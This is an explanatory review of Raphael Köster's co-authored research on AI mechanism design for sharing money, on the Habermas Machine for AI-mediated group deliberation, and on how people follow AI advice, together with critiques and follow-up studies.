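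A final experiment compared the AI with human referees. The team trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The AI won 62.4% of new players' votes in the published paper (63.3% in the preprint). The team delayed the AI's decisions to match human response times, so that speed wouldn't affect the vote. The human referees were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they didn't reward the poorer players enough for contributing a large share of what little they had.

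This comparison was uneven, since the referees had practised on three full games and a short refresher, while the AI designer had trained on millions of simulated games. Koster and colleagues replied that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. They do, but few have much experience of dividing a fund to win votes from strangers. The AI beat briefly trained amateurs, but this result doesn't show how it would do against an expert in designing such rules.

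### Is a popular rule a just one?

A rule chosen by majority vote could harm a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this risk but considered it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority, as they often are in real economies. They suggested that the AI's objective could include protections for minorities, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

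The game does contain a minority of one, the rich player. The designer trained on rational players shows that neglecting this player was a losing strategy only because the others needed the rich player's coins. A minority with little to contribute would not have this protection, so the game doesn't test the case that people usually worry about.

The game was also small, with players in the UK and the US who were recruited through crowdsourcing sites and earned at most £8. Players were rich or poor by chance, which may make redistribution easier to accept than when people believe they have earned their money. In DeepMind's summary, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) called their work a proof of concept in a simple game.

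A vote may not express a view about justice. In the survey after the vote, the strongest predictor of people's choice was which referee they thought would make them better off. Koster and colleagues concluded that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". People also rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares are very easy to predict, so their answers may partly reflect which referee had paid them more.

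In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), Sætra, Borgebund and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objected to the name "Democratic AI" and described the project as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They argued that democracy also requires political leadership, organised groups that press their members' interests, and public debate. Debate matters especially because it can change what people want, whereas a system that adds up existing preferences takes them as fixed. They worried that calling such systems democratic could help justify leaving political decisions to technical experts and the companies that own the technology.

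Koster and colleagues had already rejected "AI government" in their paper. They presented Democratic AI as a research method for finding policies, and said that elected people should decide whether to use them. Their co-author Oliver Hauser, an economist, argued in a University of Exeter statement (2022) that learning from votes keeps humans "in the loop".

These replies address who makes the final decision, but not the point about debate. The players could only choose between two rules that somebody else had selected. They could not talk to one another, propose a rule or explain a vote. Calling the method "democratic" is therefore generous, though the experiment's results don't depend on the name. Köster's later work on AI-written group statements comes closer to what the critics wanted, because it starts from people's opinions.

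### Two follow-ups with Balaguer

Balaguer led two related papers in 2022, with Köster as second author. In *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), the designer competed for votes against copies of itself, so the team didn't need to find a strong rival first. It found a similar rule with about a quarter of the data. That rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of statistical significance.

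In *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), the designer trained on simulated players who kept learning while it tracked the effects of its rule. Its goal was to maximize total welfare instead of votes. In tests with people, its rule also raised more for the group than the simpler rules did.

### A fund that can run out

The next large study also replaced votes with a measure of welfare. Its designer tried to maximise surplus, the total that players take home from a game. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues posted it as a preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), and published the final version in *Nature Communications* as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025).

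In this game the money starts in a common pool of 200 units. Each round, a mechanism hands out some or all of the pool to four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. If $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives and $c_i$ is what that player returns, the pool changes from $R$ to

$$R' = \min\left(200,\; R - \sum_i e_i + 1.4 \sum_i c_i\right).$$

The preprint's formula gives the growth factor as 1.4 instead of 0.4, which would make returns grow by 140%. The published paper corrects this. If the mechanism hands out everything, players can hold the pool steady by keeping about 29% of what they receive. A player who keeps more than that benefits at the others' expense. If everyone does so, the pool shrinks, and the game ends when it is empty.

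The team compared the AI with three simple rules that always hand out the whole pool. Each one mixes equal shares with shares proportional to what players returned in the previous round:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Here $c_i$ refers to the previous round's returns. Suppose the four players return 50, 30, 20 and 0 units. The 100 units grow to 140, which the three rules divide as follows.

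| Rule | Returned 50 | Returned 30 | Returned 20 | Returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($w = 1$) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Mixed ($w = 0.5$) | 52.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| Proportional ($w = 0$) | 70 | 42 | 28 | 0 |

The player who returned nothing does as well as anyone else under the equal rule, but receives nothing under the proportional rule. That player then has nothing to return next time, so one selfish choice or one mistake leads to permanent exclusion.

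In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played for 40 rounds, 40 groups under each of the three simple rules and 40 under the AI. Only 5% of games with equal shares lasted to the end. Under the proportional rule 60% did, but never with all four players still taking part. Inequality was also high under this rule, with a Gini coefficient of just under 0.4 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

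Groups using the AI's rule had a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 and earned a surplus about 150% greater than groups using the proportional rule. Groups using the equal and mixed rules had lower Gini coefficients, but mainly because everyone ended up with little.

It is less clear how often the AI kept all four players in the game. Its pool lasted to the end in 26 of 40 games (65%), and Köster and colleagues wrote that all four players were still active in "55% of these". No whole number of games out of 26 gives 55%, but 22 out of 40 does, so they may have meant 55% of all 40 games. If they meant 55% of the 26, the AI kept all four active in about 35% of its games, not far above the mixed rule's 30%. The AI also kept more players active on average than the equal and proportional rules did, but not significantly more than the mixed rule.

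Unlike the designer in the voting study, this one had a memory, and its method was harder to understand. It shared more equally when the pool was full and was harsher when the pool was low. It often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. This punishment came from a central manager, whereas in the foraging experiments on norms it came from other players.

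### A simpler rule that players preferred

The team then tried to reproduce the AI's behaviour with a rule that people could understand. They kept the formula for mixing equal and proportional shares, but made the mix depend on the size of the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

They chose the exponent by testing many values on virtual players. Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. With 140 units in the pool, $w$ is close to zero. It rises to about 0.1 at 180 units, about 0.32 at 190, and 1 at 200, when everyone gets an equal share. Excluded players therefore return when there is enough money to give them a useful amount.

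In a second experiment, the simple rule and the AI both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, and did not differ significantly from each other. For a third experiment, the team trained a new AI on a larger set of human games and compared 80 groups using it with 80 groups using the simple rule. The new AI produced more surplus, but also more inequality.

Players still preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play under it again. This may be partly because the researchers had explained how it worked, whereas they told the AI's groups only that the manager aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. Even so, this easily explained rule came close to the AI's surplus and shared it more equally, which makes it more useful to anyone who has to justify a policy to the public.

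A fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage would disappear as players gained experience. Groups played three games in a row, and those under the proportional rule were told how much they could safely keep. From the first game to the third, the surplus grew under the AI and fell under the proportional rule.

Koster and colleagues noted that all their participants came from the UK and the US, and that the game differs from the classic shared-resource problem. In that problem, people such as fishers decide how much to take, while these players could only decide how much to return of what a manager had given them. The study therefore applies best where someone already controls the supply, such as a lender or a body that sets fishing quotas.

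Köster presented this work in the August 2025 seminar. In its notice, the Cooperative AI Foundation emphasised that the method depends on realistic neural network models of people, since the designer learns from them. In the experiments, the virtual players predicted the main results well, including those for the simple rule, which was not in their training data.

In a later study that used no human data, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) placed simulated players in a network of overlapping local pools. Equal sharing again led to collapse, and proportional sharing kept only about half the players cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few players have many connections, a trained AI planner brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient down to about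 0.3. Oin and colleagues also derived a simpler rule from the planner, based on how many connections a player has. The simulated players changed strategy according to a fixed formula, so it is not yet known whether people in such a network would respond the same way.

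## AI as a mediator between people who disagree

A mediator helps people in a dispute find something they can all accept. The AI designers in the previous section decided how much money each player got. An AI mediator instead proposes a short text to a group, whose members say whether they agree with it and how they would change it. They vote only to choose between drafts, not to decide which side wins.

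Köster contributed to one such system, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. Köster is the sixth of 12 authors. The contribution statement lists Köster and nine others under methodology, but does not list Köster under the original idea, running the experiments or writing.

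### How the Habermas Machine works

The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in the team's summary, held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like a human mediator who talks to each side privately and then suggests terms, and the participants never talk to each other.

Suppose five people are considering whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A specially trained version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla reads all five opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements. A smaller model, called the reward model, then predicts how each person would rank the drafts.

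The system uses the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. It counts them with the Schulze method, which ensures that a draft that would beat every other draft one-on-one always wins and that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. The system repeats this to get several winners, which the participants then rank themselves.

Next, each person privately criticises the top statement. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, everyone chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

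Like the virtual players in Köster's work on sharing money, the reward model lets the system try many options without asking people about each one. When the team tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. They also found evidence that their system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that they had given instructions but no special training. Both models are now old, so the comparison doesn't show whether a current model would need special training.

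### What happened in the experiments

The study involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most recruited through a crowdsourcing site. To compare the AI with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

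The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries. The human mediators, like the referees in the experiments on sharing money, were briefly trained amateurs. A professional mediator would also normally talk to the parties and revise a proposal, which these mediators could not do.

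Criticism improved the AI's statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put work into it, so the team ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote criticisms. They ranked statements that used their criticisms above statements that ignored them.

People also moved closer together on the issues themselves. The team measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side minus the percentage on the other side, so a group split four to one scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in one out of every five discussions.

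In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. The paper's summary says that they "directly exchanged views", which suggests a conversation, but they did not discuss anything, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation works better than talking. The AI may not be essential either, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

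To estimate how much minority opinions influenced the group statements, the team converted each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

This measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in its author's own rating of the issue. Minorities gained influence over the wording, but people's views tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a stronger protection, a voting rule that guarantees minority groups some influence over the chosen statement.

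The last experiment was a citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Opinion shifted on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
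| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was marginal, and views on Brexit did not move at all. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left in Britain, so it is reasonable to ask whether the AI was biased. The team found no significant link between the slant of the statements and how people's views shifted, and concluded that bias was not the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result can't rule out a modest effect. Every group in the assembly used the AI, so the results also can't show whether some people changed their minds just by thinking about the questions.

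### Could it work for a whole society?

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists Köster as the seventh of 11 authors. An earlier version came out in August 2025. The paper is organised around a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, which is that a democracy can't easily combine wide participation, an equal say for everyone and careful thought about the issues. A national vote gives many people an equal say but doesn't involve much careful thought. Online forums allow wide participation and discussion, but organised groups can dominate them. A well-run citizens' assembly is equal and thoughtful but includes few people.

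AI could most obviously help by letting more people take part. A language model can read 1,000 written opinions, which no human mediator could combine. The authors concede that the resulting statement might be bland, and that people would struggle to check whether it reflected real opinions or ones the model had made up. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups.

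Small tables would make statements easier to check, since each person could compare a statement with only ten inputs. But they could also hide minority views. If one person at each of 100 tables holds the same unusual view, every table might leave it out, even though 100 people hold it. Tessler and colleagues say the method still needs testing.

The simulated election treats people equally by giving everyone one vote, but the reward model has to predict that vote. If its predictions are more accurate for confident writers or speakers of standard English, the election will reflect their views better than other people's. The authors suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. They also point out that designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. Someone would then have to make a political decision about how much weight is fair.

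The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can get a misinformed statement. Tessler and colleagues propose that AI could also brief participants or help them put their views into words. This might improve deliberation, but it would give the AI more influence over what people think. Tessler's team warns that one-to-one coaching adds risks of manipulation.

The authors concede several other risks. Participants might misstate their opinions to pull the result their way, or act in bad faith once a real policy is at stake. It is also unclear who should train and run such a system, and how they would protect people's privacy. They therefore want the system's output to be a proposal that people can reject, not binding policy.

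They also accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. They reply that face-to-face meetings benefit only the people in the room, while the resulting decisions may affect millions. That is a good argument for including more people, but it doesn't show that those people would understand each other.

### Agreement without understanding

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Palomo Hernández (2025) pointed out that participants write two short texts and evaluate two sets of statements, all in private, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández also argued that the system's designers had misread Habermas, who thinks people in a debate should be open to agreement but not that they must reach it.

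Some of this criticism is overstated. Palomo Hernández claimed that the design rules out ending without agreement, but a group statement can record what people still disagree about, and participants can give any statement a low rating. The complaint that the system treats fairness as maximising total satisfaction applies better to a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement, whereas the Habermas Machine compares rankings. The objection that participants don't argue with each other remains valid.

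Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, made the objection testable. High approval could mean that people had considered one another's reasons, or only that the AI had found wording that offended nobody. The survey results from the Habermas Machine experiments fit either explanation. In 60% of rounds, participants reported their view had not changed. Yet in 67% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have just preferred a better-written version of what they already thought.

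To tell the two apart, Flechtner suggested the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after deliberating, people rate a list of considerations, such as arguments and values, and rank some policies. For each pair of people $i$ and $j$, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are, $\rho(C_i, C_j)$, and how similar their policy rankings are, $\rho(P_i, P_j)$. With $n$ pairs, the index is

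$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|.$$

Two people who disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations get the top score of 1, because their disagreement makes sense. Two people who rank the policies identically (a correlation of 1) but whose ratings of the considerations are unrelated (0) score −1. If the Habermas Machine only finds agreeable wording, its statements should win approval without raising this index.

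Flechtner did not run this test on the Habermas Machine. The paper relies mainly on Flechtner's separate benchmark study of 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. When the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in human assemblies. With only basic instructions, the gain was smaller and not reliably different from zero. These results provide little evidence about a system in which people supply the opinions. They are more relevant to proposals such as *Habermolt* (2026), in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

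In other surveys from the same experiments, however, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never reported feeling pressure to adopt one. These are only self-reports, but they suggest that at least some participants engaged with other people's opinions. Other designs let people respond to each other directly. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the two sides of a dispute exchanged messages while an AI mediator followed the conversation and could step in.

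People may also be reluctant to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. The effect was strongest among people sceptical about AI. Most people have never tried AI mediation, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the results will represent the public badly, even if the system treats all participants equally.

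### How people use an AI's advice

Köster had earlier helped study how an AI's output influences people's judgement on questions with right or wrong answers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, looked at systems that handle the cases they can predict with high confidence and pass the rest to a person. They studied what to tell that person.

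Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 wildlife-camera photographs that an AI had deferred to humans, and asked whether each contained an animal. For each photograph, participants saw a message saying the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, both or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% with only the message. The team suggested that the message made people concentrate harder, but did not test this.

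Seeing the AI's guess lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no information, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so a correct guess could help less than a wrong one could hurt. They were also more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure.

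The size of the harm depends partly on the study's design. The team chose photographs so that the AI was right exactly half the time, which implies an average loss of 1.8 points. Among all the photographs the AI had passed on, it was right 57.7% of the time. If the same gains and losses applied across that full set, the average loss would be about 0.7 points. Bondi and colleagues did not expect the specific results to hold for other tasks. A later study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that withholding doubtful predictions partly protected them from the AI's errors. But clinicians missed more cases that needed attention when they learned that the AI had abstained.

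Researchers can compare people's answers about photographs with the truth. Political questions have no agreed correct answer to compare with, so it would be much harder to tell whether a mediator's statement had helped people think or had just swayed them.

### Köster's own public statements

Köster appears to have given no public interviews and written no essays or posts of his own on AI risk or governance. The closest sources are announcements of two talks. The abstract for a talk on 9 February 2022 calls building AI that aligns with human values "an unsolved problem", but it follows the wording of the paper on Democratic AI by Koster and colleagues. The notice for the August 2025 seminar at the Cooperative AI Foundation describes auctions, elections and tax codes as mechanisms that can reduce conflict between people, but includes no position on how governments or companies should control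 AI.

Others have spoken publicly about the Habermas Machine. Summerfield discussed it with The Naked Scientists in October 2024, and the lead authors, Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, presented it at a Boston event in February 2025, according to The GovLab. The views on deliberation and alignment in Köster's joint papers are therefore best read as positions Köster signed as a co-author, which may differ from what Köster would say alone.
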